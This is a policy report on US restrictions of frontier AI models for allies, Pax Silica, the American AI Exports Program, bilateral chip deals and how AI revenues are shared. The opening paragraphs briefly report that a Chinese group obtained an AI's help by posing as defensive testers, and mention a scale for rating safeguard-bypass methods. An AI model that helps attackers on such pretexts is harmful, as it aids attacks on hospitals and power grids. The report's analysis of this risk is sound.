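A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and each new user adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. In 2025, the Chinese group got help from its AI by pretending to do defensive testing, so a developer cannot rely on what users say about themselves. Anthropic says perfect resistance to such tricks is probably impossible. Washington can also argue that withholding these models protects allies, because their hospitals and power grids would be among the targets.

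Another reason to limit allies' access is that their intelligence services could use Mythos for espionage. According to Stanciuc, the model found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test, and US agencies have been testing it for digital espionage as well as defence. The United States might trust an ally with its water supply but still not want that ally's spies to have the best tool for breaking into American networks.

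Finding flaws faster also helps only if someone can repair them. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Adding hundreds of users at once could produce a long list of unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker if it leaked.

These reasons support a slow, vetted release more than they support the June order, which cut off foreign hospitals as well as foreign spies, and initially American users too. They also don't justify secret criteria. The government could publish the kinds of capabilities that lead to a restriction while keeping its evidence classified, and it could still act within hours when a model met the criteria.

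### What would a credible guarantee contain?

Woodward and Rogoyski list four elements of a guarantee: published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the United States breaks its promise. The events of June show what some of these would require.

An exemption works only if the developer already knows who qualifies. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones, and the government took two weeks to approve its first trusted partners. If the two governments had agreed on a list of allied users beforehand and Anthropic had verified them, those users could have kept their access that evening. The list would also have to cover future models, since new ones appear every few months.

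The criteria could build on a severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The June technique would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. Independent testers would have to do the scoring, because a developer has a reason to rate its own failures as minor.

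A promise from the Commerce Department would be weak, since the department could override it with another letter. Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review frontier models, with purpose-built emergency powers and a path for the United States and its allies to recognise each other's reviews. A law limiting what officials could do to listed allied users would make the guarantee harder for a president to break, though Congress could still change the law.

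Consultation can be quick in an emergency, but remedies for lost access are difficult. Refunding a subscription would not compensate a hospital that suffered an attack while it had no access. An ally could threaten to withhold something in return, such as chipmaking machines, but carrying out the threat would hurt both sides.

The ally therefore also needs a model that keeps working after a cut-off. An American developer could place an encrypted copy in a secure allied data centre, with a key that lasted, say, 90 days without renewal. The United States could still end access by not renewing the key, but the ally would have time to move to another model. Placing only older models there would limit the damage from a theft, but the ally would lack the newest abilities when it most needed them.

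Satellite navigation suggests that some allies would want their own system even with guaranteed access to an American one. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo anyway. Allies would find this harder to do in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate it rises about twelvefold in two years, while a satellite network stays useful for much longer. The United States therefore has less reason to fear that allies will build a full replacement, and less reason to offer them a strong guarantee.

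A fallback is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run open-weight or licensed models for its most important services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain is expanding its public computing capacity, and a group of British companies is using the Isambard-AI supercomputer to build an open-weight national model, which is due in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A fallback could keep essential services running during a cut-off like the one in June, but Britain would still need American permission to use the best models.

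## What have the United States and its partners agreed?

No agreement open to American allies in general guarantees them AI chips or models. The broadest agreement is Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members have so far signed only declarations of intent. The Commerce Department runs a separate programme to sell American AI abroad, in which foreign firms can fill only some roles. The firmest commitments are in deals between the United States and individual countries, but some of these deals commit the partner to invest rather than the United States to share technology.

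### Who belongs to Pax Silica

*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories of the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven, perhaps because it includes countries that joined soon afterwards. By the June 2026 summit, the Netherlands, home of ASML, had also joined, as had Norway, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

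MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten countries signed in the week of that summit. ITIF counts 25 signatories by August. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries and the European Union, also 25, and then adds Taiwan, which therefore seems to take part without having signed. Bean notes that critics call the membership inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are absent.

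The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". Shortly before signing, the Commission adopted a package that included a second Chips Act, meant to make Europe's chip supply more resilient. The declaration does not stop members from building alternatives to American technology while they cooperate with Washington.

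India signed the declaration at an AI summit in February 2026. The United States had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which put India in the middle tier, nine months earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nonetheless calls the declaration's offer of access a "volte-face".

### What the members have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, only about 500 words long, encourages joint work on every layer of AI production, from minerals and energy to frontier models. The members also intend to act against dumping and overcapacity and to screen investments more carefully. They plan to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, wording that leaves each member with its own export law.

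On access to technology, the members write that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack". This wording does not guarantee access, and because the declaration does not define a trusted partner, a country cannot be sure that signing makes it one. The declaration also does not specify a number of chips, any models, a deadline or a procedure for complaints. Norway's signature, for instance, gives it no claim on the Rubin chips planned for Narvik, which depend on a contract between Nscale and Microsoft.

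The members make no promise about money either. They state their belief that "economic value and growth will flow through and across all levels" of the supply chain, but a member whose firms earned little could not use this forecast to claim a larger share. The forecast has already come true for ASML and SK Hynix without any declaration.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It covers regulation, cooperation on supply chains and exports, and private investment. The signatories support rules that favour innovation and investment, which MLex describes as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. They also intend to expand access to computing power and to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". The statement covers both open and closed models but does not give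 any country a right to use them.

When The National reported the 35 signatures on 25 June, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was still in force, so no foreign user could access the company's two newest models. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, noted many more calls for AI sovereignty and said he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

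The seven founders, India, Qatar and the Emirates signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the declaration is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories plan five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

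The declaration is very broad. "Sensitive technologies" include know-how, raw materials and manufacturing methods as well as finished goods, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. But the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled goods or on binding joint limits on exports to China, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws partly on the Financial Times. If the Dutch government signed, for example, it would still decide for itself which ASML machines to license for China.

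According to the same report, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. Some EU members feared that such broad rules would limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had described opposition three days before the ceremony. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI.

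Signing did not shield Singapore, which the Commerce Department put on its list of risky chip destinations the next day.

### Money and construction

The State Department announced on 26 March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that examined public spending records, could not determine how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full amount would be half of what each owner planned to put into the first phase at Narvik.

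Another project, the Silicon Highway, is a system for checking sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. Companies would attach cryptographic proof of what a shipment contains, software would compare it with customs and shipping records, and low-risk cargo would pass through faster. This could help reduce the chip smuggling that export licences alone have not stopped. The State Department offered up to $50 million on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. The public listing shows total programme funding of $0, which may be an error, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm any award.

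The Philippines, also a member, may host a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. According to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026), the hub was still a proposal in November, and tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it.

Bean lists the usual complaints about Pax Silica, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed effort of its kind. Loose agreements have an advantage in a field that changes every few months. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, while the FS-X fighter took almost five years to go from first talks to development. A binding treaty on chips and models would probably have attracted fewer members and become outdated sooner. However, a partner cannot plan a data centre or a hospital system around wording as loose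 as "endeavour".

### The American AI Exports Program

The Carnegie Endowment describes Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote American AI technology and keep Chinese technology out. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, handles the sales. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of companies assemble full-stack packages, which are joint offers covering every layer of technology a customer needs, and the government promotes them to foreign buyers.

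In October 2025 the Commerce Department published a request for comments in the Federal Register and received 238. The department asked, among other things, whether to create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries or companies. The rules that followed in April 2026 do not create one.

The U.S. Department of Commerce opened the programme to applicants on 1 April (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The department named 33 groups on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied for applications that arrived on the last day. It may approve more, since Stan calls these the first group (*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

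### Which roles can foreign firms fill?

The department published the detailed rules in a Federal Register (2026) notice on 10 April. Each package must cover five layers: hardware (including cloud services), data, models, security, and applications. The biggest supplier in each layer, by value, must belong to the group. The programme excludes companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern" such as China. The table shows what the notice allows firms from other countries to do.

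| Role in the package | Open to a partner's firm? |
| --- | --- |
| Anchor, which leads the group and submits the proposal | No, and an American subsidiary of a foreign parent does not qualify either |
| Largest supplier of hardware and cloud services | Only as a "National Champion", and only in its home country |
| Smaller supplier of hardware | Yes, though goods made abroad reduce the package's US content |
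| Owner of a closed model | Only as a "National Champion", and only in its home country |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Yes, if a US-owned company installs, adapts, secures and supports the model |
| Supplier of data services, security or applications | Yes |
| Local company that installs the system or trains staff | Yes |

The company that owns a closed model must be at least 51% owned and controlled by Americans. Foreign investors can therefore hold up to 49% of it and receive that share of any dividends, but they cannot control it.

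For hardware, the department presumes that a package meets the US-content test if at least 51% of the value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. This test is hard to meet for AI hardware because partners' firms make most of the processors and memory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware in a package costs $100 million. Processors made in Taiwan account for $60 million, and American plants supply the other $40 million in servers and network equipment. If the processors' full price counts as foreign, the US content is 40% and the package falls short. If $20 million of that price pays for Nvidia's design work in California and the department counts it, the US content is 60% and the package passes. The notice does not mention chip design, so the result could depend on how officials interpret "services associated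 with the manufacturing".

The department can approve a package that falls short or ask for changes, and it can reject one that passes. This flexibility helps American companies that depend on foreign parts, but it gives a South Korean memory maker little certainty about whether its share of a package will hinder approval.

The "National Champion" exception is narrower still. Officials grant it case by case, in circumstances the notice calls exceptional, and only if they find that the foreign firm's participation advances the American national interest. A Japanese company with its own closed model could supply that model in a package for Japan, but not in one for Vietnam. These limits are hard to reconcile with the AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories hope to export "our AI stack" jointly. Under the programme's rules, partners' firms can join such exports mainly as suppliers of parts,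 data services, security and applications, while American companies hold the roles that control the relationship with the customer.

Press accounts of the 33 groups do not show how many foreign firms have joined. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) reports that 19 anchor companies lead the groups, with some leading more than one, and names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Salesforce leads another group. The notice requires every anchor to be American, so readers cannot infer foreign participation from the anchors' names.

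### What does designation bring?

Approval ("designation" in the notice) puts a package on what the American AI Exports Program website calls a "menu" that US officials will offer to foreign buyers. The group may get introductions to foreign governments, a place at official events, priority when it applies for export licences, and referrals to the agencies that finance exports. Those agencies can offer loans and loan guarantees, buy shares in a project, insure it against political risk or pay for feasibility studies.

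The notice promises "one or more" of these benefits only when officials judge that they serve the American interest. It does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer, and the department may also support a competing group. Each finance agency still applies its own lending standards.

Faster licence reviews may turn out to be the most useful benefit. A Malaysian company that buys advanced AI chips as part of a designated package may get its licence sooner. American cloud companies are exempt from the November licence requirement for Malaysia, so faster reviews matter more to foreign buyers who want to own their hardware.

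### Would companies make these deals anyway?

Months before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. This distinction affects how to count the programme's results. If the government supports ten deals worth $100 million each, and companies would have made seven of them without help, the programme has added $300 million of exports, although officials could truthfully say they had supported $1 billion.

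The list of anchors gives the criticism some support. Microsoft and IBM were selling worldwide long before the programme existed, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, Stan reports. The rules do little to filter out such sales. A proposal is generally stronger under the notice if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the department can approve a package for any foreign market, has no fixed scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of packages.

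The case for the programme rests on buyers that large American companies tend to neglect. A health ministry in a small country may have nobody who can choose servers, a model and security software and make them work together. A single package gives it one seller to hold responsible. If the package includes an American loan, the ministry can also pay over several years. China has long sold telecoms equipment abroad with loans from its state banks. Such a sale might not happen without government help.

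This argument is sound, but the programme delivers only part of what it requires. The package comes with a referral for finance rather than a loan, so the ministry may still have to wait for an agency's decision while a Chinese competitor offers money at once. A better version would give priority to places where American companies have few customers and arrange the loan before officials present the package.

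The next phase may make the problem worse. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with single deals. The "on-demand" groups they form need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, which suits a buyer who already has a data centre and wants only a model. But companies will bring deals they have already found, and those are the deals most likely to go ahead without help. The department could check whether a deal needs help by asking each applicant which competitor it faces and what would happen if the government refused to support it.

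### Deals with single countries

Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September or October 2025. These are memoranda rather than treaties. Britain and the United States planned to help researchers access computing power and to have their AI testing institutes work together. The Japanese and South Korean deals include plans to promote AI exports from both sides. None of the three deals specifies a number of chips or gives the partner a right to use a particular AI model.

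At the same time, American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain under their own plans, not as a term of the deal. In December 2025 Washington suspended the British deal because it wanted more progress on trade disputes that had little to do with AI. A partner that relies on such a memorandum therefore risks losing it over an unrelated dispute, as may have happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

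The largest sums are in separate investment memoranda, through which Japan and South Korea secured lower American tariffs. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding. Chips and AI are among the eligible industries, and the American president makes the final choice of projects. Unlike the Pax Silica declarations, the memoranda set rules for dividing the proceeds, and these rules favour the United States once the partner has recovered its investment.

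The American deals with Gulf states specify numbers of chips. On 23 November 2026, eight days after Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 of them will go to data centres operated by American companies. The 300,000 figure is a ceiling on what the department will license, and Qatar still has to find sellers with chips available.

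## How are the returns divided today?

Most of what a customer in Norway or Qatar pays for an American AI model goes to American companies, even when the model runs in a local data centre. Partners generally earn more by making components or owning shares in the American companies than by hosting data centres. The US government also gets a return, sometimes as investment in the United States and sometimes as a percentage of sales.

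### Margins along the supply chain

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. It doesn't subtract the costs of research, offices and sales staff, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money. The table uses accounts for financial years ending between June 2025 and January 2026, because OpenAI's latest known figures are for 2025.

| Step | Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin |
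| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about 43% (estimate) |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $282 billion | 69% |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | 71% |
| Chipmaker | TSMC, 2025 | $122 billion | 60% |
| Memory maker | SK Hynix, 2025 | about $68 billion | 49% after research and overheads |
| Equipment maker | ASML, 2025 | €33 billion | 53% |

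OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on leaked audited documents that the Financial Times then verified. About $6.05 billion of OpenAI's direct costs went to Microsoft, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI财务数据*, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of those costs at 81%. Total direct costs were therefore about $7.5 billion, which left OpenAI with about 43% of its revenue. Including training, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about 1.3 times its revenue.

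Microsoft's 69% also covers Windows and Office, which cost little to copy. Renting out AI chips seems to earn much less. Leaked figures for Oracle, reported in October 2025, showed a gross margin of about 14% in one quarter from renting out Nvidia servers, though Oracle said it expected 30–40% over the life of such contracts.

Anthropic's figures are more recent because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. This spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra warns against reading the remaining 42% as a gross margin, since the spending covers more than the cost of serving customers.

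These numbers allow a rough estimate of where a customer's $100 goes. The estimate assumes that the developer spends $58 on computing, as Anthropic did. That $58 is divided by guesswork into $30 for Nvidia's chips, $10 for servers and networking, $8 for power, buildings and local staff, and $10 for the cloud company. Nvidia keeps 71% of its $30. The rest goes to its suppliers, with about two thirds going to memory makers, based on Epoch AI's estimate of memory's share of component costs. The estimate also assumes that the chip and memory makers spend 30% of their revenue on equipment.

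| Who keeps the money | Of $100 (estimate) | Where it mostly goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | $42 | United States |
| Nvidia | $21 | United States |
| Cloud company | $10 | United States |
| Suppliers of servers and networking | $10 | United States, Taiwan and others |
| Power, buildings and local staff | $8 | The country with the data centre |
| Memory makers | $4 | South Korea |
| Equipment makers | $3 | Netherlands, United States and Japan |
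| TSMC | $2 | Taiwan |

The developer, Nvidia and the cloud company together keep $73. If the data centre is in Norway, about $8 stays there. If it is in Virginia, Norway gets nothing from this chain, although a local company that installs the system may charge for that separately. South Korea earns its $4 wherever the customer lives. Giving the host country all of the cloud company's $10 would raise its share to $18 and still leave $63 with the developer and Nvidia.

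The developer still has to pay its researchers and sales staff out of the $42, so it is not profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI had one of $20.9 billion in 2025. Some of the money that reaches TSMC and SK Hynix therefore comes from the developers' investors rather than their customers.

Published revenue can also be a misleading guide to how much a company keeps from a sale. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys $1 of model use through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents. The two companies may keep similar amounts.

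### What the contracts do

A **sale price** fixes the seller's return at delivery and leaves the buyer with the risk of low demand. Long-term computing contracts work similarly. Anthropic's suppliers get their money even if demand for its models falls, as long as Anthropic can pay. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, roughly half of it due before 2031. The $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026 is about four times its third-quarter revenue.

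A **royalty** is a payment the owner of a design receives each time someone else uses it. Arm, a British chip designer that SoftBank of Japan controls, collects royalties on processors that Nvidia and Amazon put beside their AI chips. It earned about $2.2 billion in royalties from all its customers in the year to March 2025. Through royalties, a firm in a partner country can earn income from data centres everywhere without paying for any of them, but it needs a design that American companies want.

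A **revenue share** gives one party a percentage of the other's sales, whether or not those sales make a profit. OpenAI pays one to Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under the latest terms, published in April (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now get one too.

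The companies did not publish the percentage or the cap. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put the rate at 20%. The Standard's *OpenAI Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US38 billion* repeats a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion, which Reuters could not verify. If both numbers are right, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue subject to sharing, and will then keep the full price of each sale.

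A 20% share of revenue can be a much larger share of profit. If OpenAI sells $100 of model use at a cost of $70, Microsoft's $20 is two thirds of the $30 profit. If the cost rises to $85, Microsoft still gets $20 and OpenAI loses $5. A partner negotiating its own agreement would prefer a share of revenue because rising costs wouldn't reduce its payment and because revenue is easier to audit than profit.

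The payments also no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The companies' previous agreement, from October 2025, would have ended the revenue share once an independent expert panel confirmed OpenAI's declaration that it had reached that level, so billions of dollars could have depended on the panel's verdict. A government that wanted its payments to change when AI reached some milestone would also need someone to judge whether it had.

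Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a cloud supplier. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. According to Bishop (2026), OpenAI brought in $10 billion the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue for that quarter. No partner outside the United States has a comparable combination of cloud sales, revenue share, technology licence and equity.

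**Equity** has probably produced the largest gains for some partners. State funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have invested in Anthropic. Qatar's fund took part in a September 2025 round that valued the company at $183 billion. By May 2026, another round had valued it at $965 billion. After allowing for the new shares sold in between, $1 billion invested in September would have been worth about $4.5 billion on paper, or somewhat less if Anthropic also issued many shares to its staff. A data centre landlord would need decades of rent to match that gain, but would still collect rent if share prices fell.

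Shares give these funds little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners. Once the company goes public, a single special share will give its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will be able to elect most of the board. A foreign government could not gain a say over who gets Anthropic's models by buying shares on the stock market.

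### SoftBank in Japan and Stargate in Abu Dhabi

SB OAI Japan is a joint venture that OpenAI and SoftBank set up in November 2025 to sell AI systems to large Japanese companies. OpenAI owns half, and SoftBank's holding company and telecoms arm together own the other half. SoftBank provides customers, sales staff and engineers who adapt the product, while OpenAI provides the models. OpenAI keeps the model weights, so the venture would have nothing to sell if OpenAI cut off access.

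Two partners that each own half of such a venture can receive different amounts of money from it. If a Japanese insurer paid the venture $100, the venture might pay OpenAI $60 for use of the model and spend $20 on Japanese staff, leaving a profit of $20. With the profit split equally, OpenAI would collect $70 in all and SoftBank $10. If OpenAI raised its price for the model to $70, it would collect $75 and SoftBank only $5. The price of the model matters more than the shareholdings, and the partners have not made that price public.

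SoftBank also promised in February 2025 to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its own group. The leaked accounts show that it paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, though not all the products it had promised to buy were available that year. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, about 11% at the end of 2025, is worth much more. At the $852 billion valuation of early 2026, each 1% was worth about $8.5 billion, roughly ten times those payments. Japan's main return from OpenAI therefore comes from one company's financial investment. Japanese engineers gain experience in installing the models but not in training them.

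Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with more than four times the capacity planned at Narvik. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with close ties to the ruling family, is building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it using Nvidia chips. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The partners announced roles rather than shareholdings, so the project is closer to a set of contracts than to a joint venture like SoftBank's.

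| | SB OAI Japan | Stargate UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns what | OpenAI and SoftBank own half each | G42's side owns the site. No published shareholding in a common company |
| What the partner supplies | Customers, staff and its share of the capital | Land, power, buildings and most of the capital |
| Who keeps the technology | OpenAI | OpenAI keeps the models and Nvidia the chip designs |
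| How the partner earns | Half of the profit after paying for the model | Payment for the site and computing capacity |
| Partner's main risk | OpenAI raises its price or sells directly | Washington withholds licences or the tenant leaves |

Abu Dhabi puts up much more money than SoftBank does for its venture, but it gets an asset it could still use if it fell out with OpenAI. If the chips were already there, G42 could look for another approved tenant. SoftBank's venture would have to find another model and persuade its customers to switch.

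### One dollar at home, one dollar in America

The United States asked the Emirates to invest in American AI infrastructure in return for the chips. In May 2025, the two governments agreed on a framework for a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE is the first part. According to press accounts, the Emirates would invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar they spent on it at home, but the White House described the promise as a commitment to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

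Reports at the time said the UAE might get 500,000 chips a year, with only a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Saudi Arabia had also promised to invest heavily in the United States. The Gulf states therefore supply much of the capital, but American cloud companies will earn a good part of the income from renting out the chips.

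Matching investment differs from a fee because the investor owns something afterwards. Let *r* be the return that the Emirates could earn elsewhere at similar risk, *s* the return on the American investment, and *m* the dollars they must invest in America for each dollar at home. To earn *r* on all the money, the project at home must return

*h* = *r* + *m*(*r* − *s*).

With one-for-one matching, *m* is 1. The next table assumes that *r* is 8% and that both investments run indefinitely.

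| Condition attached to $10 billion of spending at home | Return needed at home |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8% |
| Invest $10 billion in America at 10% | 6% |
| Invest $10 billion in America at 8% | 8% |
| Invest $10 billion in America at 6% | 10% |
| Pay a $2.5 billion fee | 10% |
| Pay a $10 billion fee | 16% |

The condition costs the Emirates nothing if the American investment earns what they could get elsewhere, but as much as a 25% fee on the project at home if it earns two percentage points less. Abu Dhabi's cost may be close to zero, because it had already promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and its funds were already buying shares in American AI companies.

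A poorer partner would find the same condition much harder to meet, because it would have to raise twice as much money and its lenders would charge more. With a cost of capital of 12% and an American return of 8%, it would need to earn 16% at home to break even. The draft export rule of early 2026, since withdrawn, copied this idea for very large orders, so it would have favoured rich states over well-run ones.

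The White House's version of the promise makes some strategic sense because it prevents the Emirates from gaining computing power faster than they add it in the United States. It also gives Washington extra leverage, because the US government can freeze assets on American soil in a crisis.

Japan's $550 billion investment memorandum of September 2025 has harsher terms. Japan and the United States divide the cash from each project equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest. After that, the United States gets 90%. On a project that produces $1 billion a year, Japan's income would then fall from $500 million to $100 million. In return, Japan got lower tariffs rather than chips, so the deal concerns access to the American market as a whole. But it shows that an investment can work much more like a loan if the investor gives up most of the later profit.

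Taiwan, which supplies the chips, made a similar promise in January 2026. Its companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and those building chip plants there can import a quota of chips free of certain tariffs. Building plants there could permanently lower TSMC's margin, because chips cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan.

### The 15% share

The US government has taken its most direct cut from sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from two weaker AI chips sold there, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for export licences.

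The Constitution forbids this kind of charge on most exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress can charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a harbour charge based on the value of cargo was a tax, because the value had little to do with the cost of the service. A 15% share of revenue looks similar. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for considering a licence application.

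The government could answer that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so chips sent straight to China are not exported "from any State". It could also say that the companies paid voluntarily, but that argument is weaker because they had to pay to get a licence. No court has had to decide, partly because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences.

Nvidia said in late August 2025 that the government had not published any regulation for collecting the money. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. At 15%, the government's share would have been $7.5 million, but it is not clear whether Nvidia paid it.

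### The 25% tariff

President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025, and the government changed how it collected the money. Since January 2026 it has charged a 25% tariff when certain chips enter the United States. Chips for China go from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them, and then to the Chinese buyer. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the detour as a way for the government to collect the 25%.

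The detour makes the charge a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. A critic could still argue that it is an export tax in practice, since the chips enter only to be re-exported and the proclamation exempts chips for most uses inside the United States. American customs law also normally refunds nearly all of a duty when the importer re-exports the goods, but the proclamation rules out that refund. The government can reply that the laboratory test serves a separate purpose, which is to confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence permits.

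The tariff is expensive for Nvidia unless the Chinese buyer pays a higher price. On a $100 sale at Nvidia's usual margin, gross profit would fall from $71 to $46. The US government would get $25 without investing anything, probably more than Nvidia would pay in corporate tax on the same sale.

For months there was little to collect from H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, as reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

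AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. A 25% tariff on that amount would be about $600 million. This is an estimate because customs officials may value the chips below their sale price, and importers pay when the chips arrive, not when Nvidia records the sale.

The total could be larger. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval. If they had passed through the United States, the tariff on them would already be due. But at an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the sales Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

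On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Unless shipments resume, the government's income from Nvidia's sales to China will stop after less than a year.

### Does the tariff reach chips for allies?

The January tariff does not apply to most chips that allies buy, because it covers only chips that enter the United States and TSMC's customers can ship directly from Asia to Norway or Japan. Chips for China must pass through the United States because the licence requires a test in an American laboratory.

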